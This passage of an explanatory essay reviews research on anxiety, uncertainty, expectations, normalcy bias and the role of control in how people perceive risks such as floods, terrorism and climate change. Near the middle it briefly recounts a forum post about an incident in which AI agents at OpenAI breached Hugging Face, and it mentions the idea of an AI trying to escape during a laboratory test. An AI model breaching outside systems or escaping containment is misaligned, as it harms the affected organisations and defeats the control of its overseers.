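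However, some of the evidence is weak. The researchers' main prediction was that people with more uncontrollable stress would learn more slowly over the course of the game. The p-value for that result was 0.008, which would usually count as significant, but correcting for the 18 tests they ran lowered the threshold to about 0.003. Only the link between anxiety and slower learning met that threshold, at 0.002. When the researchers put stress and anxiety into the same model of learning, neither had a significant effect.

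Anxiety correlated only weakly with expected change (0.124), accounting for about 1.5% of the differences between people. Uncontrollable stress had no significant correlation with expected change. The researchers adopted the model that produced these estimates only after their planned models fitted the choices badly. When 49 participants repeated the session about three days later, the reliability of their estimates was 0.48, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

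Another problem is that participants filled in the questionnaires after playing, so losing may have made them anxious. Two other measures also fit the control hypothesis poorly. Low confidence in one's ability to cope is arguably closer to low perceived control, but people who reported it did not learn more slowly or make more of these errors. Neither did people who thought COVID-19 was a greater risk.

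Later studies suggest that anxious people may react strongly to surprises in general. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) separated real change from noise in a game with 2,532 participants. A hidden bird dropped bags of coins, and players moved a bucket to catch them. A bag could land in a new place because the bird had moved (real change) or because the wind had blown the bag (noise). If a bag landed ten steps from the bucket and the player moved the bucket four steps toward it, the player's learning rate was 0.4. A sensible player has a higher learning rate when the bird moves a lot and a lower one when the wind is strong.

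On average, players did both. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression moved the bucket further after every surprise, but they did not adjust more than others when the bird became restless. The pattern appeared again in 723 of the participants who later played two simpler games, and it was stronger when they were trying to avoid losses. In the bird game, this link accounted for only about half a percent of the differences between people.

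Fang and Piray also identified 349 players who mistook wind for movement by the bird, and 315 who made the opposite mistake. The first group scored higher on anxiety and depression than the second, but a test that included players who made neither mistake found no significant difference overall.

Smaller studies have been less consistent. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, McCoy and Lawson (2025) found in a study of 80 people that noise made the more anxious ones more likely to switch choices after a loss. In their replication with 160 people, anxiety did not have this effect but did affect responses to wins. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a review, reports that some earlier studies found unusual learning rates in anxious people, some found trouble adjusting to change, and others found no relationship.

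Anxiety plausibly makes people somewhat quicker to conclude that the world has changed. But the effects are small, and the tasks involve pictures and coins. These results don't show that the nurse's stress made her overestimate how fast the climate is changing.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

Two people may both see a 9% chance that the world has changed, but only one may be able to stop thinking about it. Psychologists call the other person's difficulty intolerance of uncertainty. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress* gives Nicholas Carleton's definition of it as a lasting inability to endure the response that missing information triggers. It has two parts, a desire to know what is coming and a tendency to freeze when uncertain.

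*The effect of intolerance of uncertainty on anxiety and depression* (Andrews, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,087 adults in Britain, the United States and Australia from May 2020 to April 2021, and measured their intolerance of uncertainty at the start on a scale from 12 to 60. People who scored ten points higher on this scale typically scored about three points higher on both anxiety (out of 21) and depression (out of 24). This held after the researchers allowed for age, gender and how badly COVID-19 had affected the participants and those close to them. The people most intolerant of uncertainty improved over the year but remained more anxious and depressed than the rest.

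The sample was 91% women. The first survey took place after the pandemic had begun, so early distress may have raised people's scores for intolerance of uncertainty. The scale also overlaps with what it predicts. For one item, people report whether they find it stressful not to know what will happen, which is close to reporting whether they are anxious.

Similar correlations exist for the other two threats. *Climate anxiety among nursing students*, a review, cites a study in which students who were less tolerant of uncertainty were more anxious about the climate. In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine in July 2023 and found that those who were less tolerant of uncertainty were more afraid of robots and AI. Neither an internal nor an external locus of control had a direct relationship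 with this fear. This is only weak evidence against the control hypothesis, because the researchers measured each kind of locus with just two questions and the external pair had poor reliability.

Intolerance of uncertainty could produce dread even in people who judge the probabilities correctly. If the nurse's estimate is right and she can't bear it, correcting her facts won't help. Intolerance of uncertainty could also lead to false calm, because someone who can't stand an open question may decide that nothing will happen.

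### Expectations as reference points

Expectations also affect how much a bad outcome hurts when it comes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with what they recently expected. An employee who earns $50,000 after expecting $60,000 feels a loss, even if the salary is a raise. The model is:

u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r)

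Here m(c) is the direct value of an outcome c, and n(c | r) is the feeling of gain or loss from comparing c with the expected outcome r. In the model, losses count more than equal gains.

Suppose the nurse has belongings worth €10,000, and a flood destroys €4,000 worth of them. Each remaining €1,000 counts as one unit of value, and each €1,000 below what she expected counts as a further loss of two units. If she thought a flood had a 50% chance, she compares what is left with what she would have with and without a flood, and her further loss is the average of the two comparisons.

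| What she expected | Direct value | Feeling of loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| A 50% chance of a flood | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| A certain flood | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The water does the same damage in every row, but the loss hurts most when she was sure the water would never come. This is only true if her expectations have had time to settle. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it isn't coming still feels the loss, because the new expectation hasn't had time to replace the old one.

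Pessimism may soften a later loss, but learning to expect the worst can itself be painful. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) extended the model so that people also feel gains and losses when their beliefs about the future change, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases. On this view, the nurse suffers part of the loss on the day she reads the forecast, perhaps decades before any flood. She may also end up feeling worse after news that cancels out. If one report raises her estimate of the damage by €1,000 and the next lowers it by the same amount, she loses two units and gains only one.

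The model may also help explain why people tolerate familiar dangers. According to *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, someone who already expects to bear a risk should be less averse to that risk and to additional risks. The theory concerns money, but people who grew up below sea level may think about floods in a similar way.

How an outcome compares with expectations matters less when the stakes are very high. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who is one quart short of the water they need to survive. Another quart is so valuable in itself that this outweighs the usual tendency to mind losses more than gains. By the same reasoning, expecting a catastrophe would do little to soften it.

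### Shattered assumptions

Some expectations are so basic that people rarely notice them. In *Shattered Assumptions* (1992), the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman argued that most people assume the world is benevolent, events make sense and they themselves are worthy. Someone who believes that events make sense may believe that careful and decent people can avoid disaster. A violent crime or a sudden death can break all these assumptions at once, and the victim must both deal with the event and rebuild their picture of the world.

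In a meta-analysis of risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder, Brewin, Andrews and Valentine (2000) found that people with earlier trauma were somewhat more likely to develop the disorder after a new one. This is evidence against the idea that broken assumptions are the main cause of distress, because if they were, people who had led safe lives should suffer more from a disaster than people with earlier trauma. Whether earlier adversity helps may depend on whether people could control it, as it did for the dogs that had first learned to escape shocks.

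People usually revise their beliefs more after good news about their future than after bad news. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that this bias was present before the pandemic, faded during it and returned afterwards. During the pandemic, people responded less to good news. Their updating came closer to Bayes' rule, and they had not become worse at learning.

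*Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* reports that self-rated paranoia, the belief that others intend one harm, rose significantly during the pandemic. This fits the idea that a crisis weakens belief in a benevolent world. But optimism came back, so "shattered" seems too strong a word for what happened to it.

### Missing a real change

People who expect stability may also explain away signs of danger, a tendency disaster researchers call normalcy bias. In *The Continuity Principle* (1994), the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon described it as underestimating how likely or severe a disruption will be. They paired it with an "abnormalcy bias", which leads people to underestimate how well victims will cope, as officials do when they expect the public to panic.

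Normalcy bias can delay an evacuation because people first look for an innocent explanation. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes similar behavior in an experiment where researchers let smoke into a room while people filled in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it. Some of those who didn't report it said later that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapor from the air conditioning.

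Most people who were alone did report the smoke, so an expectation of normality can't be the whole explanation. The calm of the others in the room mattered more. A reasonable expectation is also easy to mistake for bias. If only one fire alarm in 50 at the hospital signals a real fire, a doctor who hears one is right to think that there is probably no fire. The doctor should still leave, because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could be fatal. It would be a mistake to act on the most likely outcome and ignore the worst one.

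Gradual change can also escape notice because people's idea of normal changes with it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared this with the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years.

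People commented more on the weather when temperatures were unusual, but they stopped doing so after about five years of unusual cold at the same time of year. They seemed to get used to unusual heat even faster, although that estimate was less precise. They appeared to base their idea of normal weather on the period between two and eight years earlier.

If a region warms by 0.03°C a year, someone who compares this summer with one five years ago will see a difference of 0.15°C, while someone who compares it with one 50 years ago will see a difference of 1.5°C. Moore and colleagues applied their shifting baseline to projections of rapid warming under very high emissions and found that about a quarter of years in this century would still seem cooler than normal.

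The researchers also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect did not fade even after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on the weather but still suffered from it, so in Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, the direct discomfort remained after the surprise had gone.

However, tweets about the weather are a poor guide to what people think about the climate. Someone may find a hot July unremarkable and still accept that the climate has warmed over the past century. In a survey of 1,605 people described in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, those who had experienced more record-breaking hot days in 2022 were more likely to think that daytime heat had become worse, but no more likely to believe in climate change.

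People also misjudge changes that speed up. If an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every three days, it will reach 3,200 cases after 15 days. Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days and expects the same number every three days will predict 600. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Their figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had not simply played down the outbreak. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

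The other two studies tested ways to correct the mistake. In one, some participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. In the other, everyone learned the doubling time, but some had to work out the number of cases three days at a time before giving a figure for day 15. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who went straight to day 15. In both studies, participants who received help supported social distancing more.

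The studies by Lammers and colleagues show that some people were less concerned than the facts warranted because they had the numbers wrong. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a study from Germany, likewise argues that this bias leads people to recognize danger too late, and that teaching can reduce it. Lammers and colleagues measured support for a policy, not fear, so their studies don't show that calculating more accurately causes dread.

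### Long calm followed by sudden alarm

Many people seem to ignore a threat for years and then become alarmed within weeks. Steady updating can produce this pattern, though it may look irrational. Suppose the barrier faces three record surges, each ten times more likely if the storms have changed. The colleague's estimate rises from 1% to 9%, then to 50%, and then to 91%. Each surge is equally strong evidence, but the first leaves the colleague fairly calm and the next two could cause alarm. The nurse would reach 96% after the second surge.

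This explains alarm after several warnings better than alarm after one. The colleague would need evidence 891 times more likely if the world had changed than if it had not to go from 1% to 90% in a single step, and few events are that clear. Someone who becomes convinced overnight may have started with a higher estimate than they admitted, or may be overreacting.

Exponential growth can also cause sudden alarm. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a school puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a pond on day 60. They cover less than 1% of the pond on day 53 and half of it on day 59. An observer who judges only by what is visible will be calm for seven weeks and then panic in the last few days. The alarm comes late because of the way the threat grows, and the observer's feelings about control need not have changed.

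If people's baseline shifts, by contrast, they should stay calm, since they get used to each new level. They would become alarmed only if a change came too fast to get used to or crossed an obvious line. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) describes experiments in which people saw either average temperatures over the years or yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake had frozen each winter. The trends were equivalent, but people judged the impact of climate change to be greater when they saw the yes-or-no data. The researchers' modeling suggests that such data create an illusion of a sudden shift.

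Expecting stability may therefore make people slower to believe that something has changed, but more distressed once they do believe it. To test this, researchers could ask people how much change they expect, wait for a disaster or a technological shock, and then measure belief and distress separately. People who expected stability should change their beliefs less after the first warning, but feel worse if they become convinced.

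One example is *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal account posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 after AI agents at OpenAI had breached Hugging Face. The writer works for an AI safety organization and had known the arguments about AI risk for years. A 2022 essay by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky listing reasons to expect AI to kill everyone had seemed convincing but not quite real. The writer had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15%, but thought it ridiculous that an AI might try to escape during a laboratory test.

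The writer says the incident removed "a prior that was acting as a kind of protective emotional buffer", which sounds like someone who had expected stability and no longer did. But the incident may have changed how real the danger felt more than how likely it seemed. The estimate of 5 to 15%, which the writer calls a matter of "vibes", was already high for a catastrophe and had caused little fear.

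The writer felt scared after the change, but also clearer and less conflicted, because they no longer had to reconcile the arguments with a gut feeling that nothing so strange could happen. This relief suggests that losing an assumption of stability isn't only harmful.

The post also fits other explanations. The writer had learned new facts about what AI agents would do, lost trust in the companies that were supposed to control them, and come to doubt that society would react in time. These are changes in evidence, proxy control and collective efficacy, and a single account written afterwards can't separate them from a change in expected volatility. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes its author being visibly shaken by the same incident, but also lists security failures that came to light later. Both authors wrote because their views had changed,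 and people who read the same news and stayed calm had less reason to post.

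## Does lack of control make a risk seem larger?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates and benefits of various industries and activities to estimate how much danger the public will accept. He concluded that people tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards they don't choose, such as food preservatives, if the benefits are the same. People usually have more control over risks they choose, so control might explain the difference. But Starr assumed that society had already found roughly the best balance between risk and benefit. Doubts about such assumptions led Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein to ask people directly about risks, as they explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

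### How people rate hazards

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands on 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, surgery and nuclear power. The participants who judged risk ranked the 30 by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.

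All the participants then rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales. The control scale measured how far people exposed to the hazard could avoid death or serious injury by their own skill or diligence. The others measured whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how soon it does harm, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

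*Rating the Risks*, published in 1979, compared how four groups rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, students, a club of business and professional people, and 15 experts in risk assessment. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the business club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts considered electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the other groups did.

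Experts and laypeople may have meant different things by "risk". The experts' ratings closely followed technical estimates of yearly deaths, which the researchers found for 25 of the hazards. Laypeople's ratings followed these estimates only moderately, but their answers were closer when researchers asked them about deaths rather than risk. They seem to have thought that risk involves more than the number of deaths in an average year.

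Nuclear power stood out because people feared a disaster. Nearly 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study had put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300. Anyone who expects 100,000 deaths has good reason to rank nuclear power first, however they feel about control.

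Experts and the public also disagree about pollution. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts put indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas) and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public was most concerned about chemical waste and water pollution, and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. Homeowners can test for radon and ventilate their cellars, but they can't supervise a chemical dump. This difference in control could explain the public's ranking, but so could anger, because people can blame a company for a dump but not for radon.

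### What goes into dread risk

The nine ratings were strongly correlated. For example, people tended to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well understood too. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such correlations. If pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, a single "mathematics" factor may summarize both marks. A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, from −1 to +1, and its square is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for.

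The nine scales reduced to two factors, which later researchers called unknown risk and dread risk. Hazards score high on unknown risk if they are new, their effects are delayed and people know little about them. By the time Slovic published *Perception of risk* (1987), hazards scored high on dread risk if they were uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and dreaded, and if their risks and benefits fell on different people. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more dangerous laypeople considered it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

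Control was only weakly related to dread risk in the original 1978 survey. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans and found a much stronger relationship. The control scale's loading on dread risk was −0.24 in 1978 and −0.88 in 2013, where a negative loading means that less controllable hazards have more dread risk. Squaring the loadings shows that dread risk accounted for 6% of the variation in control ratings in 1978 and 77% in 2013.

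These results do not show that Americans had come to dread a lack of control. Both samples were too small for a formal comparison, and online workers from across the country may differ from members of a civic group in Oregon. Slovic's group had also found that control was part of the dread factor by the mid-1980s. People's ranking of the 30 risks had changed little since 1978, although nuclear power now ranked second, behind handguns.

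A correlation between dread risk and perceived risk can't show that lack of control makes a hazard seem dangerous, because a dread risk score combines control with several other qualities. A hazard may have a high score mainly because it kills many people at once, and people may think it dangerous for that reason alone. Dread risk could therefore predict perceived risk even if control made no difference.

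The 2013 ratings of individual hazards suggest that control and perceived risk are only loosely related:

| Hazard | Control (7 = controllable) | Dread (7 = most dread) | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 4.9 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 2.2 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Smoking | 5.0 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Surgery | 2.7 | 4.6 | 45 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.7 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Vaccinations | 3.7 | 2.6 | 20 |

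Nuclear power fits the idea that people consider uncontrollable hazards risky. However, people thought handguns and smoking were more controllable than most of the 30 hazards and still considered them very risky. They thought vaccinations were less controllable than either, but considered them among the safest of the 30.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also used regression, which estimates the effect of each scale while holding the others constant. A hazard that was one point more controllable had a perceived risk 14.7 points higher, the opposite of what the control hypothesis predicts. They point out that people knowingly take on many of the hazards at the top of the list, such as smoking, firefighting and police work.

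This result is also weak evidence, since the regression used only 30 hazards to separate nine overlapping scales. Control ratings correlated at −0.80 with how involuntary a hazard was and at −0.70 with how much people dreaded it. To isolate control, researchers would need many hazards that people dread and don't choose but can easily control, and few exist. In the 1978 survey, the simple correlation between control and perceived risk was −0.04, practically zero.

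The question about control was also limited to the skill and diligence of the person at risk, so the nurse in Rotterdam would have to rate a flood as nearly uncontrollable even if she fully trusted the engineers at the storm surge barrier. The scale does not measure proxy control or collective efficacy, which matter more for global threats.

### Dread and perceived risk

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tested whether dread and perceived risk are the same thing, as researchers sometimes assume. They used a larger survey by Slovic's group, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards. The number of deaths that people expected from a hazard in an average year strongly predicted how risky they thought it was (standardized effect 0.37), but not how much they dreaded it (0.05). People also rated things they enjoyed as less risky and dreaded them less.

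Risk and dread were less clearly separate when Gregory and Mendelsohn simplified the ratings into low, middle and high, because expected deaths then predicted dread as well, with an effect of 0.23. They left control out of the analysis because they wanted to advise risk managers, who usually can't change how controllable a hazard is. Their results therefore suggest that people can dread a hazard without expecting it to kill many people, but not that lack of control is the reason.

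To look for the emotional part of dread risk, Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, gave 1,838 people from 28 countries either neutral or emotionally worded questions about hazards. The emotional wording was associated mainly with different ratings of personal control and free choice, and did not change how severe people thought the consequences would be. Griffiths concluded that dread risk is mostly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor related to control and choice.

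This supports the link between control and feeling, but it also suggests that the feeling may not change people's estimates of harm. The wording came before the ratings, so emotion may have changed people's sense of control rather than the reverse. The nurse may feel that floods are uncontrollable partly because she is already afraid of them.

Another problem is that most of these analyses use each hazard's average rating. Even if people on average consider nuclear power both less controllable and more dangerous than bicycles, the people who feel least in control of nuclear power may not be the most worried about it. To test whether they are, researchers have to compare different people's ratings of the same hazard, or change how much control the same people feel they have.

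### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but angry people tend to feel more certain about what has happened and more in control. If a sense of control affects how people judge risk, the two emotions should lead to different judgments. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner tested this prediction in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). They proposed that each emotion predisposes people to see unrelated events in a similar way to the event that caused it.

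In one of their four studies, people chose between two ways of fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Fearful people tended to prefer the certain option, and angry people were more willing to gamble. This choice measures how people feel about taking a risk more than how large they think the risk is.

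In two other studies, people estimated their chances of various events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Angrier people were more optimistic and more fearful people were more pessimistic, and the difference was largest for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous. In the last study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger and found similar effects on risk estimates. People's sense of control statistically accounted for the difference between the two emotions' effects.

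Lerner and other researchers then ran a national experiment with 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, described in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. People whom the researchers made fearful gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions, while those they made angry gave lower estimates and planned fewer. The fear and anger that people already felt showed the same pattern. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher government policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

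This is some of the best evidence that fear can make a danger seem larger, because the researchers induced the emotions in a large, representative sample. It is weaker evidence about control, because fear and anger also differ in certainty and blame, and any of these three differences could explain their different effects. The researchers also induced the emotions with material about terrorism, and frightening news about terrorism may contain good reasons to expect more of it.

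### Did the findings on anger replicate?

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans. They submitted their plans for peer review before collecting the data. They were concerned that some of the original results were only marginally significant, and that one study compared small groups of unusually angry or fearful people instead of using everyone's scores.

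More fearful people were again more pessimistic. Angrier people were also slightly more pessimistic about their future (the correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15), but they tended to be more fearful too (the correlation was 0.54). Angrier people were more optimistic only after Lu and colleagues adjusted statistically for fear and happiness.

Even after this adjustment, angry people were optimistic mostly about good events, such as having their achievements reported in a newspaper. They were more pessimistic about bad events such as cancer or a car accident, and almost as pessimistic as fearful people. Dread is about bad events, so this seriously weakens the idea that anger makes dangers seem smaller.

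Hopeful participants were more optimistic about ambiguous events, contrary to Lerner and Keltner's theory. The theory implies that hope is pleasant but involves little certainty or control, so hopeful people should be pessimistic about such events, as fearful people are. The result may mean that an emotion's pleasantness matters more than the sense of control that comes with it. But psychologists often define hope as including a sense that one can reach one's goals, so the hopeful participants may have felt more in control than the theory assumes.

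Chambers (2024), the editor who handled the replication for the reviewing platform, gave *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* a fair title. However, Lu and colleagues did not repeat the study that induced emotions, so they tested only whether emotional people judge differently, not whether the emotions cause the difference.

Later experiments on risk-taking also complicate the original account. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state in 307 students, then asked how willing they were to take risks. Students in the neutral state were the least willing, which does not fit the idea that fear makes people cautious. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017), which Lerner co-wrote, presents evidence that anger leads men, but not women, to take more risks. People may take a risk because they underestimate it or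 because they don't mind it, so neither result settles how emotions affect estimates of danger.

### Hazards that people think they can control

The opposite bias has stronger support. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events were less likely. They were especially optimistic about avoiding bad events that seemed controllable, such as developing a drinking problem.

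*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (2002), by Cynthia Klein and Marie Helweg-Larsen, combined earlier studies and found that people who thought they had more control over a bad event were more optimistic about avoiding it. The strength of the link varied by nationality and between students and non-students. *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, a review, concludes that feeling in control lowers people's estimates of their own risk more than it raises their estimates of other people's risk.

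A drinking problem and a burglary differ in many ways besides control, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing nuclear power with bicycles. The psychologist Frank McKenna avoided this problem in *It Won't Happen to Me* (1993) by asking people about their risk of a road accident as drivers and as passengers. They thought they were less likely than average to have an accident as drivers, but not as passengers. The roads and cars were the same, so control is a likely explanation, although drivers may also overrate their skill.

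Some of this optimism may be accurate. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers each have a 2% chance of an accident this year and the other ten, who are reckless, each have a 20% chance. The average is (90 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 3.8%, so 90 drivers would be right to say that their risk is below average. Bias is clearer when a group's estimates can't all be true, for example if the reckless drivers also say their risk is below average.

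National surveys after September 11 also found that people thought they were safer than others. On average, Americans put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack in the coming year at about one in five, and the average American's chance at nearly one in two. The two averages should have been equal, and both turned out to be much too high. People can therefore think they are safer than others and still greatly overestimate their own risk.

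If control makes people underestimate familiar risks, an uncontrollable hazard could seem larger by comparison even though people judge it more accurately. Suppose the nurse has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in a car accident over ten years and the same chance of dying in a flood. The nurse estimates the flood risk correctly but puts the chance of a fatal car accident at one in 4,000 because they trust their own driving. The flood therefore seems four times as dangerous as the car. A researcher who assumed the car estimate was right would wrongly conclude that the nurse was exaggerating the flood risk. Comparing people's estimates with actual death rates would show which estimate was wrong.

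### Compensatory control

According to compensatory control theory, people need to believe that the world is orderly, so when they feel less able to control their own lives, they look for order elsewhere, for instance in a powerful God, a strong government, a hidden pattern or an enemy with a plan. The theory might explain why some people who feel powerless come to believe that somebody is secretly directing events.

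Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky tested part of the theory in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), which reports six experiments. In some, they lowered people's sense of control with a puzzle that gave random feedback, so nobody could solve it by reasoning. People then looked at grainy pictures, only some of which contained a faint object. Those who had received random feedback were more likely to see objects in the pictures that had none. In another experiment, people who recalled a situation where they had lacked control were more likely to suspect a conspiracy behind ambiguous events.

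In *God and the Government* (2008), Aaron Kay and colleagues asked people to recall a good event in their lives that either had or had not been under their control. They used good events so that a bad mood could not explain the results. People who recalled an uncontrollable event expressed more belief in a God who controls what happens. Kay and colleagues also compared survey answers across many countries and found that people who felt less control over their lives wanted the government to take more responsibility.

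Enemies may also make the world seem more orderly. Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild found in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010) that people attributed more influence to an enemy after a threat to their sense of control. Thinking about an enemy of uncertain strength then made them see less risk in the world and feel more in control. The researchers suggested that people find it easier to cope with one enemy than with countless dangers that could strike at random.

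If this is right, low control could make a risk seem larger or smaller, depending on whether people have found someone to blame. The nurse might find floods less frightening once she has decided that a few oil companies are to blame. This reverses the usual assumption that people who see powerful enemies must also see more danger.

Attempts to repeat the main experiments have had little success. In *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control Do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception* (2018), Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder report no reliable effect across a series of experiments that used several ways of lowering people's sense of control and several measures of illusory patterns.

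In *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs* (2018), Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated Kay's experiment on God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. People who recalled a lack of control did not believe more strongly in a controlling God in either country, and a Bayesian analysis favored no effect. Kay was a co-author, which makes it harder to blame the result on a misunderstanding of the original method. Among the Americans, but not the Dutch, people who generally felt less control over their lives did believe more in such a God.

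*Does Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Beliefs?* (2020), a meta-analysis of experiments by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt, found that lowering people's sense of control did not increase their belief in conspiracies overall. There was some sign of a small effect in studies that asked about particular conspiracy theories instead of general statements about secret plots. This is a much weaker claim than supporters of the theory that lack of control leads to conspiracy beliefs had made, and it doesn't establish whether a lack of control leads people to believe in conspiracies about AI.

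The correlations have held up better than the experiments. People who feel they have little control tend to want more from governments and, in some countries, from God. But poverty, illness or a dangerous neighborhood could cause both the feeling and the desire. A person with little money may want more government help because they need it, without any psychological need for order.

The failed experiments may also have changed people's sense of control too little. Remembering one uncontrollable event for a few minutes is very different from living through a war or losing a job. This could explain why the laboratory effects disappeared while the correlations did not. If so, the original experiments were poor evidence for the theory, because they used the same mild methods.

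Testing the control hypothesis requires making people lose control over something unrelated to a threat and then asking them to judge the threat. Researchers could use Whitson and Galinsky's unsolvable puzzle to take away control. Participants in the large replications answered questions about pictures, God and conspiracies instead, so we don't know whether the puzzle would change how likely people think a flood is.

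## Is loss of control what people dread about climate change?

The nurse in Rotterdam can do almost nothing about the climate by herself. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. If her household emits 20 tonnes a year for 50 years, it will emit 1,000 tonnes, a billionth of that amount. Cutting those emissions to zero would prevent about half a billionth of a degree of warming.

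Humanity emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so at this rate it will emit another trillion in 25 years. If all countries stopped now, they would prevent about 0.45°C of warming over that time. Countries acting together therefore have a great deal of control, even though a single household has almost none.

Nearly everyone has as little control over climate change as the nurse, so a lack of personal control can't explain why she dreads it and her colleague doesn't. If control matters, the two must differ in how much control they think they have, how much they believe people can achieve together (collective efficacy), or how much they trust governments to act for them.

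### Tipping points and fatalism

People could also lose collective control over climate change by crossing a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. As Greenland's ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Past a certain point, much of the ice could disappear over many centuries even if the climate stopped warming.

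Suppose a treaty signed before that point would lower the chance of losing the ice sheet from 0.8 to 0.2, an absolute ΔP of 0.6. If countries sign the same treaty too late, the ice sheet will be lost whether they sign or not, so ΔP is 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who understands this may dread a loss of control that hasn't happened yet, and may find each year of delay harder to bear than if countries could make up for it later.

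Tipping points can also encourage climate fatalism, the belief that it is too late for anyone to do anything. This goes much further than the nurse's accurate belief that her own emissions hardly matter. Tipping points don't justify fatalism, because the climate has many thresholds. Even if Greenland's ice were already certain to melt, lower emissions could slow the melting and would still mean fewer dangerous heatwaves.

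### What young people report

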